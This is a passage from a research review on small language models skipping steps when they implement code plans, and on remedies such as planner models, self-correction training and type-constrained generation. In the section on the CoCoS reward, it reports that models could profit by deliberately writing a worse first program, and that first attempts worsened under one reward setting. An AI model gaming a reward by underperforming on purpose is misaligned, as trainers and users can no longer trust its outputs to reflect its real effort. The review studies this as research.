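| Sarvam-30B | 12.1% | 35.9 points | 17.8% | 12.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 33.8% | 38.9 points | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The last two columns are percentages of the outputs that showed intermediate values. In the four models with 7B parameters or fewer, the first mistake was a skipped step in an average of 7.0% of these outputs and an early ending in 1.7%, so these models were about four times as likely to skip a step and carry on as to stop early. Arithmetic mistakes were much more common than either, at 35% to 58%.

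For most models, the first mistake came in the first 10% to 40% of the procedure. This is evidence against the idea that models follow a plan correctly until near the end. It fits the compounding model, in which long procedures usually go wrong early. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, about half of 95-step procedures would contain a mistake by step 14. But these positions include every kind of mistake, so they don't show where models skipped steps.

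Under-execution increased in every model as procedures got longer, but the increase did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. Among the DeepSeek-R1 models, it was much larger for the 7B version than for the 1.5B or 14B version. The published figures give only the change, so the 1.5B model's increase may be small because it already left out many steps in short procedures.

The label count is also a rough measure. Panda and colleagues checked 150 outputs by hand and found that the label was right for 132 of them. Some models had copied out the procedure without calculating anything, which made their outputs look more complete than they were. Magistral's under-execution rose by 38 points, but leaving steps out was rarely its first mistake. It may often have made an arithmetic mistake and then failed to finish.

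Accuracy rises with size within the DeepSeek-R1 family, from 3.9% to 19.7% to 31.0%. But OpenThinker2-7B scored 49.0%, more than any of the larger models in the table. It has as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1-7B, and both usually show their working, so the 29-point gap between them must come largely from something other than size.

Two other 7B models, from Mistral and Ai2, scored 2% or less, but that may have more to do with the prompt than with limited capacity. Its instructions were to give every intermediate step but also to output nothing except a tagged answer. In a published example, Ai2's model answered 42, the sample answer in the prompt, when the correct result was 8.

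Panda and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to code. A wrong number in an arithmetic procedure usually makes every later result wrong, whereas a program that is missing a check may still work for most inputs. Each arithmetic step is also explicit, while the model has to decide how to write each step of a coding plan.

### When the plan and the knowledge are both supplied

Sinha and colleagues provide the best evidence that size itself affects execution. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

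In a test of Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B and Google's Gemma 3 models from 4B to 27B, all except the two 4B models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept a running total correct for more turns, even though later turns required no more knowledge than earlier ones. This supports the capacity explanation better than Jin and colleagues' results do, because the models had everything they needed and each step was easy. But even Qwen3-32B had less than a 50% chance of a fully correct total by turn 15.

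Larger models might be more reliable because they have several internal ways to reach the same result. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this by combining several answers from a smaller model, but that didn't help as much as using a larger model.

Sinha and colleagues also found that the chance of a mistake at each turn grows during the task, whereas the simple compounding model assumes it stays constant. This is partly because the text gets longer. Even when the team replaced a model's earlier answers with correct ones, the model was less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, although larger models lost less accuracy. A model's own earlier mistakes also make later ones more likely. Accuracy fell further as the team inserted more wrong answers into the earlier turns.

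Increasing model size did not fix this second problem, which affected even models with more than 200B parameters. If it also occurs in code, one mistake would make later ones more likely, and omissions would become more common towards the end of a program. That pattern could be mistaken for truncation even if the model never stopped early.

Training a model to reason before each answer made a bigger difference. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were no longer affected by earlier mistakes, even when every previous answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3, with 670B parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could add more than 100. A model's size alone therefore doesn't determine how many steps it can carry out.

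Sinha and colleagues caution that their findings describe current models and might change with training on the task. They also measured wrong totals, which can come from bad addition as well as from a skipped word.

### Preparing for code that comes later

Some parts of a program depend on what comes after them. For example, `import math` belongs at the top because of a function call further down. A model that writes one token at a time may leave out the import unless it has already begun to represent that call internally. Researchers call this early representation latent planning, because the plan isn't written in the output.

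Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested for planning with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". They count this as planning only if an internal representation of the later word causes the model both to write that word and to choose the right word before it.

In a test of five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, the two smallest always chose "a", the more common article. Only the 14B model got more than 80% of the sentences that needed "an" right. In a similar test, models under 14B could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

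The 4B and 8B models had internal features for the planned word. When Hanna and Ameisen made those features five times as strong in sentences the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. These models could therefore represent the word but didn't use it strongly enough, so their failure wasn't due to a complete lack of capacity.

Planning further ahead was rare at every size. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, even the 14B model usually chose its rhyme near the end of the line and did little to prepare for it.

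Hanna and Ameisen offer two explanations for the effect of size. Planning takes a lot of capacity to learn, so a small model may use its limited parameters on simpler patterns first. Standard training also does little to make models plan. If a model in training wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Training a model on its own output could do more to make it plan, without making it larger.

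These results may not carry over to code. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found planning in Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has only 2B parameters, on tasks from the Python benchmark MBPP. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python numbers as item 1. An internal feature for that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

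Of 60 tasks that the instruction-trained version had solved, it planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the rest fitted neither label clearly. The base version, which has the same size and design but no instruction training, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

The base model also planned, but sometimes towards the wrong token. One task was to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The base model had features for the "2" in this formula and for a minus sign that led to an incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula, so it already had the capacity to solve the problem but didn't select the right plan.

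A difference as large as 7 out of 13 versus 11 out of 11 would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But the comparison is somewhat biased, since the researchers chose only tasks that the instruction-trained model had solved. The planned tasks may also have been harder. And a model with a written plan in its prompt can refer back to that plan, so it may need less latent planning than these models did.

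### What training can explain

A small model may leave out the checks because training hasn't taught it where to write them. It learns which tokens usually follow others, and a return statement often follows a loop directly. Unless the training examples regularly put a check between them, the model may skip it even when the plan includes it. A larger model trained on the same text might learn the rarer pattern from fewer examples, in which case size would matter even without a fixed limit on what the small model could do. Jin and colleagues did not examine the training data, so their results can't test this explanation.

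Models of the same size can behave differently. The base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B responded in opposite ways to a request for step-by-step reasoning, and 7B models varied widely in how often they ran out of tokens while reasoning.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested how model size and training interact. They trained ten models on either short solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems or long ones with a lot of self-correction. The table gives the Qwen2.5 models' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

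| Model size | Trained on long reasoning | Trained on short reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

Li and colleagues found that models with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short examples of reasoning, while larger models learned more from long ones. Four Llama models showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that small models have a limited "intrinsic learning capacity". This describes what a model can learn from certain examples, which is different from how much of a plan it can carry out once trained.

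Other results from Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge matters too. A 1.5B model already specialized in mathematics lost much less from training on long solutions than the general 1.5B model did. They suspect that a lack of knowledge about the subject is a key reason small models learn poorly from long solutions.

The choice of training examples considerably affected scores even when model size was fixed. The 3B Qwen model scored 33.5 after training on long solutions from a 32B DeepSeek-R1 model, and 45.9 after training on a mixture of one part long reasoning to four parts short. The first score alone would therefore underestimate what a 3B model can do.

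Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since two of the five benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems. Li and colleagues also used greedy decoding with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and small models often get stuck in loops under those conditions. Training on long examples may have made loops more likely, which would lower a model's score even if it had learned the mathematics. None of the benchmarks involved code.

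Some small models write a check in one situation and leave it out in another, so their size does not make writing it impossible. This is the strongest evidence against a simple lack of capacity. The models in Mahmud and colleagues' laptop study included checks much more often when the prompt asked for secure code, and Qwen3-8B wrote its hashing check from a single prompt but not in a conversation.

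Small models may still have trouble keeping track of a check while handling other demands, since unrelated requests before a task hurt Qwen3-8B more than they hurt most of the other models Rawal and colleagues tested.

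## What reduces these failures

The right remedy depends on the failure. If a model runs out of tokens while reasoning, forcing it to answer can recover some lost programs, but it won't restore a check that the model leaves out of its answer. A better plan can help if the check was missing from the reasoning, while training or testing may help if the model reasoned about the check but left it out of the code. Most studies report only pass@1, which measures how many programs work, so we rarely know which faults a remedy fixed.

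### Plans from a stronger model

The simplest remedy is to have a stronger model write the plan. Jin and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on six collections of Python tasks. One of these, MHPP, has 210 hand-written problems with longer descriptions than HumanEval's. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Collection | No plan | GPT-5-Mini's structured plan | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
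|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 18.2 | 16.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeHarmony | 60.1 | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| HumanEval | 78.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| MBPP | 57.2 | 52.8 | 58.4 |
| MHPP | 8.6 | 38.1 | 39.0 |
| OpenEval | 39.3 | 45.5 | 46.1 |
| Average | 43.6 | 49.9 | 53.2 |

Jin and colleagues give the average without a plan as 44.65%, but the six scores behind it average 43.6%. The average for "Let's think step by step" is 44.65%, so they seem to have swapped the two.

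GPT-5-Mini's plans raised the average by 6.3 points, mostly because of MHPP, where the 7B model passed 18 tasks without a plan and 80 with one. Adding "Let's think step by step" alone raised the number passed from 18 to 46, so some of the original failures may have come from the form of the answer. On the other five collections, the plans added an average of 1.7 points and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning added 5.5. A long reasoning chain can contain a finished function, so the 7B model may sometimes have copied code instead of writing it.

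In Jin and colleagues' 12-language comparison, plans written by GPT-5-Mini raised the average score of six models by 4.73 points, while short plans written by a specially trained 7B model lowered it by 2.77. These averages count the dynamically typed languages twice, because most figures in the rows labeled "static" are actually averages for all 12 languages. Counting each language once gives a gain of about 5 points and a loss of about 2.

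Wang, Sun and colleagues tested newer and smaller models in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). They asked one model for a short numbered plan that kept the task's edge cases but contained no code, then gave the plan to another model to implement. Each planner wrote three plans per task, and the scores are averages of the results. They switched off reasoning mode in every model where it was optional. The table shows the percentage of 175 LiveCodeBench problems solved.

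| Model writing the code | No plan | Its own plan | GPT-5.6-Sol's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 10.9 | Not tested | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14.3 | Not tested | 34.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 23.4 | 19.4 | 40.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.9 | 17.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.6 | 26.3 | 51.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.1 | 25.9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
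| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | 66.9 |

Giving Qwen3-4B plans written by GPT-5.6-Sol, a large OpenAI model, doubled its score and cut the gap between the two models from 41 points to 17. More than half of the original gap therefore came from Qwen3-4B's difficulty in working out what to write. With the same plans, Qwen3-32B, which is eight times as large, scored only 3.4 points higher than Qwen3-4B.

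Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model slightly smaller than Qwen3-32B, scored 68.0% with these plans. Better training probably explains much of its lead. However, the problems date from early 2025, so the training data of the newer models, including the planner, may have contained some of them.

Gains were smaller on Code2Bench, a set of 217 Python functions with explicit rules for their behavior. GPT-5.6-Sol's plans raised Qwen3-4B from 24.9% to 34.6%, close to the 36.9% that GPT-5.6-Sol scored without a plan. The smallest models sometimes did better with plans from a weaker planner. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 26.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans and 23.4% with GPT-5.6-Sol's.

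Using a large model as the planner loses some of the benefits of running a small one. The task description has to leave the user's machine if the planner runs elsewhere, and the user pays for a call to the large model.

### Plans written by small models

A small model that wrote good plans would avoid those costs. In 2023, Yang and colleagues tried to train one with a method called COTTON, because most small models wrote poor plans on their own. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether each plan for a HumanEval problem described the same behavior as the reference code. More than 96% of GPT-4's plans passed, but for most small models fewer than 60% did.

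To make the training data, Yang and colleagues collected functions with descriptions and removed those with invalid code or mismatched descriptions. They then used GPT-3.5-Turbo to discard trivial functions, write a plan for each remaining one and reject plans that didn't match the code. They used the resulting 9,000 examples to train Meta's CodeLlama with LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. The finished planner runs on a single consumer graphics card.

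One plan in their data is for a function that returns the second-highest odd number in a list, or −1 if there are no odd numbers. The plan returns −1 if the list has fewer than two odd numbers, which also covers a list with exactly one, a case the description doesn't mention. But for [5, 5] it returns 5, which is wrong if the two numbers must be different. So even a plan with an explicit check can miss repeated values, which caused the 7B model's error in the second-smallest task.

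Later results give little reason to rely on small planners. The trained 7B planner in Jin and colleagues' study did more harm than good. Wang and colleagues tested three models of 3B to 4B parameters with their own plans on two benchmarks, and the plans lowered the score in five of six comparisons. Qwen3-8B gained about 2 points on each benchmark from its own plans, but Ministral-3-8B lost 3 to 5.

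Planning ability also varies among models of similar size. Ministral-3-3B scored 26.5% on LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-4B's plans, compared with 19.4% with its own.

A model that plans well may still write incorrect code. One LiveCodeBench problem concerned the smallest and largest elements of every subsequence with at most *k* elements. Qwen3-8B planned to sort the numbers and count how often each would be the smallest or largest, which avoids listing every subsequence. Its code for this plan was wrong, but Ministral-3-8B wrote a correct program from the same plan. Ministral-3-8B had failed with its own plan, which used a more complicated method.

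### Reminders and shorter plans

Jin and colleagues recommend that plans for small models be shorter, favor concrete steps and include reminders such as "Remember to import required modules". They didn't test this advice, and some of their results count against shorter plans. DeepSeek-R1's chains were about ten times as long as GPT-5-Mini's plans, yet they raised the 7B model's score across 12 languages by far more, from 64.2% to 73.3%. A fair test of length would have the same planner write long and short versions of each plan.

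Mahmud and colleagues came closest to testing a reminder on small models when they prompted them for secure code. The prompt made checks more common, but many functions still lacked checks that appeared in the models' reasoning.

A reminder at the start of a long task may also lose its influence as the text grows. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated reminders of a plan on agents that fix bugs in real software projects. The plan had four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and validate the change. In one version of the experiment, the software inserted the plan again after every five steps.

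The reminders improved success rates for all four models. They made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely but barely changed how closely the others followed it. The smallest model, Devstral-small, has 24B parameters, so these results don't show how well reminders work for the small models discussed here. The plan also covers stages of work, whereas a model writing a single function may need a reminder about one line.

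Longer instructions can make results worse. When Liu and colleagues added a sensible extra stage, running the project's existing tests before and after the repair, DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer problems. Removing a stage also lowered performance, and an incomplete plan could be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it tended to submit faulty changes instead of finding and correcting them.

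### Training on ordinary code

If a small model leaves out steps because of its training, more training might help without a larger model or better plans. Wang and colleagues trained three small models on one million ordinary programming examples, then tested them with the same plans as before. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder on Code2Bench.

| Model and prompt | Before training | After training |
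|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no plan | 15.2% | 21.2% |
| 1.5B, GPT-5.6-Sol's plan | 23.4% | 30.3% |
| 3B, no plan | 20.3% | 25.8% |
| 3B, GPT-5.6-Sol's plan | 30.6% | 34.1% |

After training, the 1.5B model did about as well with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans as the 3B model had before training. The examples weren't designed to teach plan-following, so general coding practice seems to have helped the model use a plan. On LiveCodeBench, however, the same training raised the 1.5B model's score with these plans by only 1 point. It also lowered Gemma-3-4B's score without a plan from 18.9% to 13.7%.

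### Training a model to correct itself

A model could also write a program, look for mistakes and try again. Prompts alone don't seem to make small models do this well. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to revise its MBPP programs without telling it whether they were right. Its score rose only from 43.8% to 44.6%. When the model wrote a critique of each program before revising it, the score fell to 38.2%, because it broke 8.4% of the programs and fixed 2.8%.

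With criticism from GPT-4.1, the model fixed 7.0% of its programs but broke 9.0%. Of its revised programs that were wrong, 93% were almost identical to the first attempt, compared with 32% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Cho and colleagues therefore trained small models with a method called CoCoS. In training, the model writes a program, receives a fixed instruction to correct any errors and writes a second program. Software tests both and calculates a reward from the share of tests that each passes, $r_1$ for the first and $r_2$ for the second:

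$$R = (r_2 - r_1) + 0.5\,r_1 = r_2 - 0.5\,r_1$$

Training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. The tests influence only the reward, and the model never sees their results.

| First program | Second program | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fails every test | Passes every test | 1 |
| Passes every test | Passes every test | 0.5 |
| Fails every test | Fails every test | 0 |
| Passes every test | Fails every test | −0.5 |

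The negative reward discourages the model from breaking a correct program. But correcting a wrong program earns more than getting both programs right, so the model could gain by getting the first one wrong. The first programs got worse when Cho and colleagues cut the reward for keeping a correct program from 0.5 to zero, but not when they left it at 0.5.

After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B passed 45.0% of MBPP on its first attempt and 54.2% on its second. It fixed 11.0% of the programs and broke 1.8%. Its score rose less on HumanEval, which was not part of the training, from 29.3% to 32.3%. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B went from 48.2% to 60.4% on MBPP but only from 22.6% to 25.0% on HumanEval.

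One correction added a missing check to a program meant to sum all amicable numbers up to a given limit. Two numbers are amicable if each equals the sum of the other's proper divisors, as 220 and 284 do. The first program added up the divisor sums without testing whether any numbers formed such a pair. The second program included the test, so the model could add a missing condition without an error message, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

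The experiments also suggest that size alone doesn't explain small models' poor self-correction. An earlier training method, designed for large models, failed on Qwen2.5-1.5B, apparently because the model's two answers were too similar. After Cho and colleagues trained the model to give different answers, the method no longer collapsed.

### Learning to write code before the explanation

Training examples usually put the reasoning before the code. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) found that models performed better when the examples put the code first and the explanation after it. Changing the order improved performance by a relative 9.86%, which would raise a score of 50% to about 55%.

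A model trained to write code before explaining it can't use the explanation to write the code, so the benefit must come from what the model learned in training. Writing the code first would also prevent overflow, but the model couldn't work through a hard problem before answering. Reasoning first greatly improved Qwen3-32B's scores on contest problems, so the better order probably depends on the task.

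### Preventing type errors during generation

Software can stop a model from writing some errors in the first place. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, did this for TypeScript, a statically typed language based on JavaScript. Their method has three steps:

1. The software picks a token from the model's probabilities.
2. A checker determines whether the program so far, with that token added, could still become a program with no type errors.
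3. If it could, the software keeps the token. Otherwise, it sets that token's probability to zero and picks another.

Suppose the program so far ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number. `parseInt` requires text, so the checker rejects a comma after `num` but accepts `.toString()`, which converts the number to text. An ordinary compiler can't make this check because it requires a complete program. The checker has to search for operations that could turn the unfinished expression into the required type.

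Mündler and colleagues applied the method only to programs that had failed to compile. The table combines their HumanEval and MBPP results, with the last column calculated from the pass rates.

| Model | Programs with compiler errors | After type constraints | Additional programs passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 170 | 71 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35 | 9 | 17 |

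The method removed more than half of the 2B model's compiler errors, but only 15 of the 99 additional programs that compiled passed their tests. For the 27B model, 17 of 26 passed. Nogueira and colleagues also found that a small model's program often has other faults once the type error is gone.

Generation took 35% to 38% longer for the 2B model. The checker usually accepted the first token, so most of the extra time went to checking rather than to running the language model again.

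Type rules can catch an omitted branch if it leaves the function without a value to return. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, with a loop that returned the first divisor it found. The function had no return statement after the loop, so it returned nothing for a negative input. Because the declared return type was a number, the checker did not allow the function to end there, and the model then added `return 1`. Any other number, such as 7, would also have satisfied the type rules.

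### Adding missing imports

Missing imports are easier to repair because a fixed rule can add them. *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents LlmFix, a tool that corrects inconsistent indentation, removes extra text after the function and adds missing import statements. It would repair the 32B model's fractions program by adding `import math` at the top.

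LlmFix fixed 17.1% of 12,837 faulty HumanEval programs from 14 models, the smallest of which had 1.3B parameters. It raised pass@1 by an average of 7.5% across HumanEval and MBPP. These figures combine all three repairs, so imports account for only part of the gain. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

The tool takes about 11.5 milliseconds to run and doesn't need another model. But this kind of rule can't supply a missing data type such as `Voucher`, which someone has to design.

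### Catching an omitted check

An automatic tool can detect an omitted check only if the omission breaks one of the tool's rules. The second-smallest function returns infinity for [1, 1] when it should return None. The table compares that fault with the unsafe write in the sorted-list task and the missing import in the fractions task. All the code is in Python unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Missing test for infinity | Write past the end of a list | Missing import |
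|---|---|---|---|
| Type constraints in TypeScript | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Automatic imports | Not caught | Not caught | Repaired |
| Python's bounds check at run time | Not caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Running an ordinary example | Not caught | Caught | Caught |
| Running an example with equal elements | Caught | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

Type constraints don't catch the first fault because TypeScript treats infinity as a number. Python stores infinity as a float, so a Python type checker could flag the fault if the function declared that it returned an integer or None. But it would also flag the correct program, which keeps the second value in the same float variable.

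Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find undefined names and some paths that lack a return statement. To find the missing test for infinity, it would need a rule for this particular function. One such rule is that the result must be None or an element of the list:

```python
assert result is None or result in lst
```

With [1, 1], this assertion stops the program because infinity isn't in the list. However, it would still pass if the result were the wrong element from the list, and a small model that left out the original check might leave out the assertion too.

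Running the examples in the task description would also catch the fault, because they include [1, 1]. Tests without equal elements would miss it, and using them to choose between programs can make a faulty choice more likely. *Route-Align-Verify for Functional Correctness in Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that generates several programs, runs them on the visible tests and prefers the shorter program in a tie. If two programs differ only in that one leaves out the check for infinity, and no visible test uses equal elements, this method picks the faulty program because it is shorter.

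Weak tests can also keep a model from using a better plan. In *PaT*, a model first writes several programs, and the process ends if any of them passes the tests. Otherwise, a planner divides the task into smaller ones, which the model solves and tests in the same way before combining the results. This avoids planning on easy tasks, but a program that omits an untested step can pass, and then the planner is never used.

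Run-time bounds checks help only when an omission leads to a bad index. Python and Java have them built in, and C++ programmers can get them for common containers by using `at()` instead of square brackets. The checks stop the program before it reads or overwrites the wrong memory, but they don't fix the code. When Nogueira and colleagues let models retry after such errors, only 4.5% of the programs then passed every test.

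A different method for the second-smallest task would make the omission easier to catch. The plan could be to remove duplicates, sort the values and return the item at index 1. If the code doesn't check that at least two values remain, the input [1, 1] leaves a list with one item, and Python raises an IndexError. The program then crashes instead of returning infinity, so the error can't spread unnoticed to the rest of the program.
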